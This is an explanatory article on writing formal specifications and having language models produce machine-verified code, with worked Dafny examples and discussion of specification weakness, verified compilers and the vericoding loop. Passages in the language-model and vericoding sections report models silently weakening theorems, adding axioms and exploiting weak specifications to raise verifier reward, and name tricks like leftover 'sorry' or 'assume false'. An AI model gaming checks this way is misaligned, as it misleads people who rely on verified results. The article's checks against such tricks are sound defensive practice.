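# Getting correct code from a formal specification with a language model, and why correctness is hard to state

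## What a formal specification is and what a proof about code shows

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, with a machine checking every step of the proof. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces the idea to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists developed logical methods for reasoning about programs. Testing runs a program on a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows, including unusual ones that testers would not think to try. For decades proofs required so much expert labour that engineers reserved them for a few critical pieces of software, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

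Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed how much work this takes. A person can now give a model a formal specification and get back a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. A very small program is the easiest place to see what such a proof shows.

### The largest number in a list

Take the request "write a function that returns the largest number in a list". It sounds complete, but an empty list has no largest number. The function could stop with an error, return zero, or leave the problem to whoever calls it, and the English doesn't settle which. A formal specification has to. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier (a program that checks mechanically whether code meets its formal specification), one version is:

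```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> xs[i] <= m
```

The top line declares a method that takes a sequence of integers `xs` and returns an integer `m`. The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must prove and the code may assume before it runs. Here, the precondition is that the length of `xs` is above zero. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the code ends. Here, they are that `m` is a member of `xs` and that no element of `xs` is larger than `m`. Logicians write preconditions and postconditions together as a Hoare triple, {P} s {Q}. *Hoare Triples and Dafny*, a University of Maryland teaching file, defines this to mean that if the statement s starts in a state satisfying P, and if s eventually terminates, then the final state satisfies Q.

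The example follows Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a file that the Linux distribution packages with Dafny, with the names changed. The file also contains a short lemma showing that the two postconditions leave room for only one answer. Suppose m₁ and m₂ both satisfy them. Since m₁ is in the list, m₁ ≤ m₂; since m₂ is in the list, m₂ ≤ m₁; so they are equal. (The comment at the top of the file calls the two postconditions "preconditions". Dafny ignores comments, so no check could catch the slip.)

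Now the code:

```
{
  m := xs[0];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |xs|
  {
    if xs[n] > m { m := xs[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

This code is correct, and Dafny rejects it. The trouble is the loop. Lists can have any length, so the loop can run any number of times, and the verifier cannot try them all. It needs a loop invariant: a statement that is true when the loop starts and true again after every pass. The version that Dafny accepts has three of them, between the `while` line and the loop body:

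```
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> xs[i] <= m
```

The last of these means that `m` is at least as large as every element the loop has checked so far. According to Dafny's guide for beginners, the verifier first proves that the invariant holds on entry. This is easy here because `n` is 0, the loop has checked nothing yet, and `m` is the first element. The verifier then assumes the invariant at the start of an arbitrary pass and proves it for the end of that pass. During the pass, `m` becomes the larger of its old value and `xs[n]`, so it is at least as large as the first n + 1 elements, and `n` goes up by one. The loop stops only when `n` is no longer below the length of the list. Together with the bound on `n`, this gives n = |xs|, so `m` is at least as large as every element in the list, which is the postcondition.

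This is mathematical induction, which lets a short argument cover lists of every length. Dafny also proves that the loop ends, because |xs| − n shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero. Termination needs a separate proof because a Hoare triple applies only to runs that finish, so a program that loops forever would satisfy any triple.

*Miscellaneous Dafny Examples* lists the original file among programs that verify successfully. However, Dafny may reject a correct program. According to its guide, an error can mean either that the code and the specification disagree or that the tool could not find the proof, and it can be hard to tell which.

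### From intention to running program

Between what somebody wants and what a computer does there is a chain:

intention → formal specification → source code → running program

A verifier checks whether the source code meets its specification. If the programmer starts `m` at 0 instead of at the first element, the function still works on any list that contains a number of zero or above, so a careless set of tests would pass. On the list −3, −1, however, it returns 0, which is not in the list. Dafny rejects this version because it cannot prove `m in xs`.

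If we instead change the specification by deleting `ensures m in xs`, a program that finds the largest element and adds one to it meets what remains, and with suitable invariants Dafny will accept it. If we delete the other postcondition instead, a program that returns the first element meets the specification. In both cases the code meets its specification, but the specification does not express what the person wanted. No verifier can catch this by itself, because it has no access to the person's intention to compare with the specification. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls a specification's fidelity to its purpose "entirely separate" from the program's adherence to it. Fedorin adds that fidelity usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language will not easily supply it.

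Some wrong specifications are noticed because nothing can satisfy them. Without its precondition, the specification of `Largest` requires a program to return a member of the empty list. Every attempt fails, so the author looks for the reason. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof assistant Lean, gives a mathematical example. It is a plausible rendering of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but no proof of it will compile. Errors that make a specification demand too much tend to be found this way, but those that make it demand too little also make the proof easier, so no failed proof alerts the author.

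A weak specification can still show up later, when other verified code depends on it. Dafny's guide gives the example of an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, which a method that always returns 0 would also satisfy. When Dafny verifies code that calls the method, it uses only the method's postconditions, not its body. It therefore cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, even if the body computes it correctly. The failed proof can alert the author that the postcondition is too weak, but only if someone tries to prove something about the calling code.

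Whether the running program matches its source code depends on the compiler and the machine, and an ordinary compiler comes with no proof that it is correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a verified compiler, describes an ideal arrangement in which the compiler is also proved correct, so the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

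### How the tools differ

Dafny and Verus leave most of the proving to an SMT solver, a program that settles many logical formulas automatically. Each tool turns the annotated program into proof obligations, logical conditions that must all hold if the program meets its specification, and passes them to the solver. The person (or the model) supplies the facts that the solver won't find on its own, mainly loop invariants, and sometimes intermediate assertions and small lemmas. Verus does this for Rust, a language for low-level systems code, and *Verus* (2023) presents it as a way to write specifications and proofs in Rust itself. The annotations are "ghost code". *AutoVerus* (2024) explains that Verus uses them to build the solver's queries and can then erase them, leaving the original Rust program. Verus also adds unbounded integers for use in annotations, because solvers handle fixed-width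 machine integers poorly.

In Lean and Rocq, the user states a theorem and builds an explicit proof of it. The theorem might be, for instance, that for any non-empty list, `Largest` returns a member that no other member exceeds. The user builds the proof with tactics, which are commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones until none is left. Tan gives a minimal example: with a hypothesis `h` that a = b and the goal b = a, the tactic `exact h.symm` reverses the equality and completes the proof. Lean uses the tactics to assemble a complete proof object, which a trusted core program, the kernel, then checks. Rocq, known until recently as Coq, dates from 1984 and works in much the same way. These systems can express far more mathematics than a solver can handle, but somebody has to write out reasoning that Dafny would often find automatically.

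TLA+, from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes designs rather than code. His *A High-Level View of TLA+* presents a system as a condition on its starting states plus a relation that defines which steps from one state to the next are possible. An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. The usual tool, TLC, generates the reachable states and checks the invariants in each. If one fails, TLC prints a shortest sequence of steps that leads to the failure. TLC can check every reachable state only for a finite instance, which the user picks. In 1998, engineers began using TLA+ to check the protocol that kept memory consistent in the EV7 processor. *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, by Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, reports that the largest feasible instance of that protocol had three processors, one cache line, two data values and about 12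 million states.

Such a search can miss bugs that appear only in larger instances. In an earlier protocol, the same team found a bug that needed four processors and more than 15 messages, and they believe that only a written proof could have exposed it. For EV7, they found about 70 errors in the TLA+ specification, most of them introduced in translating the informal design documents, compared with five in the design or implementation. TLC found about 90% of the 70. It could do so because the engineers had formally specified both the protocol and properties it should have, so TLC could detect contradictions between them. Lamport warns that a formal model above the code level does not prevent coding errors.

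### Where the language model comes in

A language model writes code as it writes prose, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. After `m :=` in the function above, the model might usually continue with `xs[0]` and occasionally with `0`. Two runs of the same request can differ at that point, and everything afterwards depends on which token was drawn. So one run may produce a correct loop, and the next a program that sorts the list and takes the last element, or one that fails on negative numbers. Including the formal specification in the request shifts the probabilities, but does not constrain the output the way a verifier's check does.

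A verifier works well with a language model because it applies the same test to any program the model writes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nonsense in a proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a model repeated this loop, at times for hours unattended, writing a proof script, compiling it, diagnosing the error and revising. In about four days it produced a 7,800-line Rocq proof for one stage of a compiler. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand.

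The same essay warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Tan found a related problem in training, where the specifications were fixed but some were weak. Tan rewarded models for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier, and the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended tasks. Pushing a model to satisfy a checker reduces the first kind of failure, code that misses its specification, but it can also lead the model to exploit gaps in the specification.

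### Proofs in bulk

Proofs about code could once take years of human work. By Kleppmann's account, verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Similar work is now being done on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and Smith (2026) gives their size in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have reservations about the rush, but they grant in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

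Now that machines can produce proofs so easily, people have started asking what exactly those proofs show. Xena looked at the Lean files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October 2026. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch is a serious problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument, but it matters less for software, because users need the right property proved and seldom care whether the proof matches a written one.

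Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and to the choice of abstractions and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that being true, but their example is fair. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude formalize a software kit and got 16 bug-fixing changes from a couple of short prompts. This fixed many bugs, but it doesn't show whether the kit is now correct.

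For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could use a program to compare the proved statement with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Often there is no existing statement to compare against. When the company Axiom announced a verified classification of the finite simple groups, the statement alone relied on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

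## Saying what correct means

`Largest` was easy to specify because two short postconditions allow exactly one answer. Sorting is harder to specify than it looks, because the obvious specification accepts a program that discards the whole list.

### Sorting a list

A sorting program should turn [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3, 3]. A first attempt at a postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning that no element is larger than the one after it. The list [1, 2, 3, 3] passes, but so do [5] and the empty list, since neither has neighbouring elements to be out of order. A program that returns the empty list for every input therefore meets this specification, and Dafny will verify it without any invariants.

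Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* makes this mistake. It recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks a general condition on every output. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that each element is no larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list passes. That function would fail the two ordinary example tests, which appear just above the sample test as the old-fashioned method.

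The repair is to require the same elements in the output as in the input. If "the same elements" means the same set, this is still too weak, because a set does not record repeats. The lists [3, 1, 3, 2] and [1, 2, 3] have the same set of elements, so [1, 2, 3] passes, and so does [1, 1, 1, 2, 3]. The condition has to be that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Dafny has a type for this, the multiset:

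```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

Now [1, 2, 3, 3] is the only output that satisfies the postconditions. Every other input also has only one valid output. Suppose two lists both satisfy the postconditions for the same input. They have the same smallest value, and it comes first in both because both are in order, so their first elements are the same. If we remove that element from each, the remaining lists are still in order with equal counts, so their next elements are also the same, and so on to the end.

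The specification determines which list the program returns but leaves much else open, including running time and memory use. A program could meet it by trying arrangements of the input one by one until it finds an ordered one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. Dafny would still be right to accept the program, because it terminates and meets the specification.

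A specification of sorting may also need to require stability, which means that elements that tie keep their original order. Suppose the list holds employee records in alphabetical order, and we sort them by department. We would probably like the names within each department to stay alphabetical, which a stable sort guarantees. Stability doesn't matter for integers, because equal integers are indistinguishable. But two different records can tie for first place, so the uniqueness argument above fails for records. To specify a stable sort, we can attach to each record its original position and require order by department first and by position second.

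Many sorting functions let the caller supply the comparison, which may be inconsistent. For example, it may put a before b, b before c, and c before a. The postcondition above compares every element with every later one, and no arrangement of a, b and c satisfies it, so no program can. A version that compares only neighbours is equivalent for integers, but here it accepts [a, b, c]. The usual solution is to add a precondition that the comparison is consistent. The specification then permits any behaviour when it isn't, including a crash. Ordinary data can cause this inconsistency, because floating-point numbers include a "not a number" value, and every ordering test against it is false.

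A function can also do things besides returning a value. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a course text on software construction, describes a function that should return the sum of the absolute values in an array. The code overwrites each entry with its absolute value and adds them up. For −5, −3, −2 it correctly returns 10, but a caller who then asks for the plain sum of the same array also gets 10, not −10. The code is wrong only if we assume that a function may change nothing its specification doesn't mention. Dafny enforces this assumption by letting a method change only the existing objects listed in its `modifies` clause.

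### Compression

For a compression program, the natural condition is a round trip:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x

A compressor and decompressor that both leave every file unchanged satisfy this requirement. So do a compressor that writes every file out twice and a decompressor that throws away the second copy.

Suppose we add that the compressed file must always be shorter than the original. No program can meet this specification. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so at least two originals would have to share a compressed form, and the decompressor could not return both. We could instead require that the compressed file never be longer than the original, but a compressor that changes nothing would meet that requirement.

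People want a compression program to shrink the files they actually have, so a formal specification has to define which files those are. If the specification named a collection of files and limited the collection's total compressed size, a program could meet the limit by containing the whole collection and compressing each file in it to a serial number, while doing nothing useful for any other file.

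The round trip also covers only files that the compressor wrote. The decompressor may still crash or fill the disk when given a damaged or malicious file. And if other people's software has to open the compressed files, the output must follow a published format, which the round trip doesn't require.

### When one specification is stronger than another

We can state all this generally. Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for the postcondition relating the input to an output y. A program f that always terminates meets the specification if

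P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)), for every x

MIT pictures a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs, with the programs that meet it inside. One specification is stronger than another if its region lies strictly inside the other's. Nobody can list all programs, so in practice one compares the conditions. A specification (P₂, Q₂) is at least as strong as (P₁, Q₁) if

P₁(x) ⇒ P₂(x), for every x

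P₁(x) ∧ Q₂(x, y) ⇒ Q₁(x, y), for every x and y

To prove this, let f meet (P₂, Q₂) and take an input x that satisfies P₁. By the top line, x also satisfies P₂, so Q₂(x, f(x)) holds, and by the bottom line, Q₁(x, f(x)) holds too. The implications between preconditions and between postconditions run in opposite directions because a stronger specification constrains the output more and the input less.

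The course text's running example is a function that finds a value in an array. One specification assumes the value occurs exactly once and requires the function to return its index. A second allows the value to occur more than once and accepts any matching index. It is stronger because the program must handle more inputs. A third, which also requires the lowest matching index, is stronger again. A fourth allows any array and requires either some matching index or −1 if there is none. It covers more inputs than the third but doesn't require the lowest index, so neither of these two is stronger than the other.

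A stronger specification is not always better. The strongest possible specification has an empty region, which lies inside every other region, so no program can meet it.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives an example of a specification that needs strengthening more than once. A program takes a number C and must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. They then try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and get 1 and 14. They add that neither A nor B may be 1, but −1 and −14 still satisfy the specification. Smith's example ends there. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 leaves only 2 and 7 for 14, in either order. But 13 is prime and has no such factors, so no program can meet the specification until a precondition rules out primes. Even then, 12 can give either 2 and 6 or 3 and 4.

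A specification fixes the output uniquely if

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′, for every x, y and y′

and it can be met only if every x that satisfies P(x) has at least one y that satisfies Q(x, y). The lemma in Debian's file proves the uniqueness condition for the largest element, and the argument about removing the smallest value proves it for sorting integers. Such a proof is worth having. If the right answer satisfies the specification and only one answer can, then no wrong answer gets through. (It is still possible to specify the wrong thing uniquely, for instance by writing ≥ where ≤ was meant, which gives a perfectly good specification of sorting in reverse.)

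A specification should sometimes allow more than one correct output. If two routes are equally short, the driver seldom cares which one the program picks, and a tie-breaking rule would make work for every later programmer. A caller who needs any copy of a value in an array doesn't need the one with the lowest index, and if the specification doesn't require it, the search can start from either end. A published compression format can fix what the decompressor returns for each compressed file without fixing what the compressor produces, so that people can write better compressors later and existing files will still decompress. A specification for a program that generates secret keys must not fix the output uniquely, because the keys would then be predictable.

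In all these cases, "correct" means correct relative to some specification. Ernst, in the University of Washington lecture slides *Comparing procedure specifications*, says it is meaningless to call a program correct without reference to a specification. When a program does not match its specification, either or both may be wrong.

### Kinds of correctness condition

Sorting and compression have short correctness conditions, but much software doesn't, and how people can state the condition varies a lot between programs.

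| Form of the condition | Examples | A bad program that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| A relation simpler than the algorithm | Sorting, factoring, shortest routes | One that needs 77 years |
| A round trip | Compression, encryption, saving and reloading a document | One that changes nothing |
| Agreement with a reference program or written standard | A fast version of a slow, clear routine; a file parser | One that copies the reference's mistakes |
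| A safety property | Never crashes, never reads outside an array | One that stops at once |
| Rules as long as the code | Income tax | One that repeats the specification's misreading of the law |
| Use and taste | A word processor that people like | Any program, since there is no formula to fail |

Safety properties are popular because they apply to programs that nobody could specify in full. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, gives the example of the checker built into the Rust compiler. The checker guarantees that a program in the safe part of the language will not cause memory errors, whatever else the program does.

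Correctness can be defined as agreement with a reference program, but the reference may not define a result for every input. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three wrote `n + 1`. The company counts this as a change of meaning, because Python integers grow without limit, whereas C leaves the result undefined when a signed integer overflows. That judgment seems harsh, because the two functions agree on every input for which C defines a result. If the precondition is that no overflow occurs, the translation is correct. It is wrong only if the original programmer relied on what one particular compiler did on overflow, which the translator could not have learned from the C code.

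Written standards have gaps too. The company Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, starting from a well-maintained standard and consulting the people who wrote it. But users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each a little differently. Galois could not classify most of the PDFs in a large collection as good or bad. Its finished specification matched neither what PDF readers actually do nor what Galois thought they should do.

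The article argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are the exceptions because they have a clear boundary, a mathematically simple description, and users who agree on what the system should do. It doubts that anyone can write a precise and coherent specification for a web browser or a word processor. Years of trying to specify PDF support this doubt, but the argument about browsers is by analogy.

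The goal of a program that computes income tax is clear, but no short relation captures the rules, as "in order, with the same counts" does for sorting. A formal specification therefore has to contain the same brackets, thresholds and exceptions as the code. Proving that the two agree will catch clerical errors, but someone who misread the statute may well have made the same mistake in both.

In his talk *a new way to think about specifications*, Daniel Jackson of MIT (2018) separates correctness from "pleasantness", meaning how well the planned behaviour serves the need behind the system. He suggests that researchers focused on correctness while pleasantness mattered more. People often can't judge pleasantness until they have something to use. Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *LLMs and Building Abstractions*, discuss a rule of thumb that the first specification is at best a hypothesis. If so,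 even a valid proof that the code meets the first specification can be of little use a month later.

### Is a detailed specification already code?

Programmers like to share a comic strip whose point is that a specification precise enough to generate a program is already code. If that were true in general, there would be little sense in asking a language model to turn specifications into programs, because the hard work would be finished once the specification was written.

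Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), by Gabriella Gonzalez, defends the comic strip with a real case. OpenAI published a system called Symphony, which manages coding agents, along with a specification document from which an agent is supposed to be able to rebuild it in any language. Much of the document turns out to be database fields, pseudocode and formulas in a thin coat of English. One passage, for example, gives the delay before the system retries a failed task, in milliseconds, as

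min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), cap)

Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell from the document. The result had several bugs, and after fixes it still made no progress on a ticket that asked for a blank repository.

This was one attempt at one project, with the tools of March 2026, and the document is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. But the retry delay is a good example, because the formula doesn't implement any simpler condition; the formula is the requirement. Anyone who specifies the delay exactly has to write down that formula or an equivalent.

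Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* argues the opposite. A specification corresponds to a set of programs, and code is one member of that set, so the two differ whenever the set has more than one member. Suppose a businessperson asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, then adds that it should be a text box on a website. This leaves open which web framework to use and whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the businessperson would be happy with any of the results, the specification was sufficient, even though it was far from comprehensive.

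In a footnote, Wayne restricts the set to good-faith implementations, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. A human programmer or a language model might well apply this restriction unasked, but a verifier won't. If the postcondition covers only the number in the text box, the verifier will also accept the converter that mines cryptocurrency. So a request that is enough for a sensible reader can be much too weak as a formal specification.

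The clearest counterexample to the comic strip is a specification that nobody knows how to implement. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives a TLA+ specification for a program that settles the twin prime conjecture, the statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The simplest such specification is "print yes if there are infinitely many such pairs, and no otherwise". It is exact and allows only one output. Either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" meets it, but when the post appeared nobody knew which. Factoring is a milder case. Checking that A × B = C takes one multiplication, but finding A and B for a large C can take an infeasible amount of computation.

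So the argument holds for rules that take as long to state as to code, like the tax tables and the retry delay, and it holds trivially when the specification is itself a reference program. It fails for relations, round trips and safety properties, where the condition can be much shorter than any program that meets it and contains no hint of how to compute the answer. The question doesn't arise for matters of taste, because they have no sufficient formula to compare with the code.

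Imperial College London also claims that the full formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, but the essay gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for software that consists mostly of special cases, but clearly false for a sorting library.

One advantage of code as a specification is that people can run it. In 1989 Hayes and Jones argued against executable specifications, saying that the need to run them limits what one can express and can harm implementations. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied that checking a specification against what users want is extremely hard, and that running it gives them immediate feedback. Both arguments still hold. "A × B = C" is a better specification than any factoring program, but someone who ran a program made from it would have noticed the answer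 1 × 14 within a minute.

### Conditions on several runs, and on the machine

Some requirements are precise but don't fit into a postcondition, such as the requirement that a function's running time reveal nothing about a stored password. Suppose the function compares a guess with the password and is specified to return true exactly when the two are equal. This fixes the output, and an ordinary loop that stops at the first wrong character meets it, but the loop runs longer when more of the leading characters are correct.

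That loop is also a security hole. It runs slightly longer when the guess begins with more of the right characters, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, where blind guessing might need about 209 billion. Cryptographers therefore want constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. With p for the public input, such as the guess, and s and s′ for any two secrets:

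time(p, s) = time(p, s′)

An ordinary postcondition can't express this, even if we count the running time as part of the output, because it accepts or rejects each run separately. A run that takes three microseconds and a run that takes five are each harmless alone, but the difference between them is the leak. Computer scientists call a condition on sets of runs a hyperproperty. Specifying the secret-key generator also requires one, because any single key looks fine, and we can detect that a generator always returns the same key only by comparing runs.

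An ordinary verifier can check a property of pairs of runs if two copies of the program are combined into one. To check for constant time, the copies receive the same public input and different secrets, each copy counts its steps, and the verifier proves as a postcondition that the counts agree. But these are steps in the source code, while an attacker measures time on a physical machine. A compiler may turn constant-time source into machine code that branches on the secret, which is correct by the usual standards because the output is unchanged. According to Trail of Bits, most programming languages give programmers no way to ask for constant time, and until very recently developers had to write assembly by hand to get it. The company has since built extensions to the LLVM compiler that preserve the property.

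### The world outside the program

Everything so far concerns what happens inside a computer, but people usually want software for its effect outside it. Smith raised this concern in a 1985 paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had actually detected signals reflected by the rising moon. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference, because the designers had not thought of the moon and so would have left it out of the specification as well as the program.

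A proof of correctness compares two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, that both rely on the same simplified picture of the world. The proof doesn't check that picture against the world itself. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He still considered proofs useful, because trying to write one forces people to spell out the picture and often reveals mistakes.

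Smith's other example is a contract for a refrigerator. The refrigerator must keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. But a good refrigerator would break the contract if its owner unplugged it or put a working toaster inside. The contract's postcondition is too weak, and its precondition is missing. These gaps seldom matter between people, because both sides read a contract with common sense.

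Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave turned this worry into a method. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, keep three kinds of statement apart. The requirement R describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification S describes what the machine does where it touches the world. The environment facts E hold whatever the machine does. The developer's job is to find an S for which

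E, S ⊢ R

meaning that the requirement follows logically from the environment facts and the specification together.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, and the requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software can only sense coins and pushes on the barrier, and send signals to lock and unlock it. It can't detect an entry or make anyone pay, so the specification has to rely on facts about the environment. Every entry needs a separate push, so it is enough to keep the number of pushes from exceeding the number of coins. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the machine should lock it once the coins are used up, before the next visitor pushes. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before another push, so the specification requires the machine to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push.

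Suppose the damper wears out, and a second visitor can push after 400 milliseconds. Software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, and the proof that it does is still valid. But people get into the zoo without paying, because one of the facts in E is no longer true.

According to Zave, the full framework came two years later in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which treats the environment as the only thing that matters for requirements. The framework adds to Smith's warning a place to write down the assumptions, where a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. For Thule, E would have had to include the claim that only missiles produce radar echoes of that kind. An astronomer might have objected to that claim, though no method can guarantee that someone will.

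Jackson's talk gives an example in which the assumption looked reasonable. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted certain braking systems disabled whenever the aircraft was in the air. Software can't observe this directly, so the specification relied on pulses from the turning wheels and required those systems to be disabled when there were no pulses. This works as long as the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is on the ground. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 touched down on a wet runway and its wheels did not spin up at first, so for several seconds the software kept those systems disabled, as its specification required.

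## Having a language model write code from a formal specification

A language model that turns specifications into code is like a compiler in that it takes an exact text and produces a longer one that nobody wants to write by hand. Unlike the best compilers, it comes with no guarantee that its output is correct.

### What a verified compiler guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. Write B(p) for the behaviours that a program p can show from outside: what it reads and writes, and whether it terminates. Slightly simplified, CompCert's theorem is

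B(compile(S)) ⊆ B(S), for every source program S that compiles and has no undefined behaviour

So the compiled code behaves only in ways that the source allows. It need not have every behavior the source allows, because C leaves some choices open, such as which side of an addition to evaluate first, and the compiler may settle them. CompCert may also refuse to compile a program, but the theorem applies to any code it returns.

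One proof therefore covers every C program given to CompCert. This is possible because a compiler is a fixed collection of translation rules, which can be proved correct one at a time. Having fixed rules also makes faults in an ordinary compiler repairable. If a rule mistranslates division by a negative number, a developer can correct the rule, and such divisions will then compile correctly in every program.

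The corresponding theorem for a language model would be that the program it writes meets the specification, for every specification and every random choice of tokens. This is false, since the same request can produce a correct program on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model mishandles empty lists, its developers have no rule to correct, because the behavior comes from billions of numerical parameters and no particular one of them is the rule for empty lists. They can train it on more examples with empty lists, which should make the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out, and may change the answers to unrelated requests. So somebody has to check each program the model writes.

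The model's task is also harder than the compiler's. A C program already contains an algorithm, whereas the specification of `Largest` doesn't contain a loop. Any tool that starts from a specification has to search for a program, and the search can fail.

Compiler writers sometimes check outputs one by one too, a technique called translation validation. CompCert does this when it decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers. The code that makes the decision has not been proved correct, but a small checker that has been proved correct examines each result. A language model with a verifier works similarly. The verifier provides the universal guarantee that whenever it is sound and accepts a program and proof for any specification, the program meets that specification.

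### The vericoding loop

Having a language model write both code and proof for a given formal specification is usually called "vericoding", a term from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The paper contrasts it with "vibe coding", where the model writes code from a description in ordinary language.

A task is a file with gaps in it. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The file defines a valid list of bits and a function `str2int` that gives the number a list stands for. It then declares a function `add` and requires that its result be a valid list and that

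str2int(add(a, b)) = str2int(a) + str2int(b)

The body of `add` is missing. In the Lean version the proof is missing too, and the word `sorry`, Lean's marker for an unfinished proof, stands in both places. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A script sends the file to the model, which returns one piece of text for each gap.
2. The script puts these pieces into the original file, so the model has no chance to edit the specification.
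3. The script searches the pieces for known ways around the checker, such as a leftover `sorry`, or `assume false` in Dafny, from which anything follows.
4. The verifier runs. If it accepts the file, the loop stops. If not, the script sends the failed file and the error messages back to the model, and the model tries again.

Bursuc and colleagues allowed five tries per task, or ten for arithmetic on very large numbers.

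For `Largest`, the model might first reply with a loop that has no invariants. Dafny reports that it could not prove the postconditions. The model then adds invariants, but writes the bound on the counter as 0 ≤ n < |xs|, which fails on the last pass, when n reaches |xs|. On the third try, the model changes < to ≤, and Dafny accepts the code.

Step 2 is needed because general coding agents sometimes got past a hard problem by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem, as Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) also lock every definition that the specification depends on, because redefining a term such as "valid list" can weaken the specification even when its text is frozen.

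### The arithmetic of retrying

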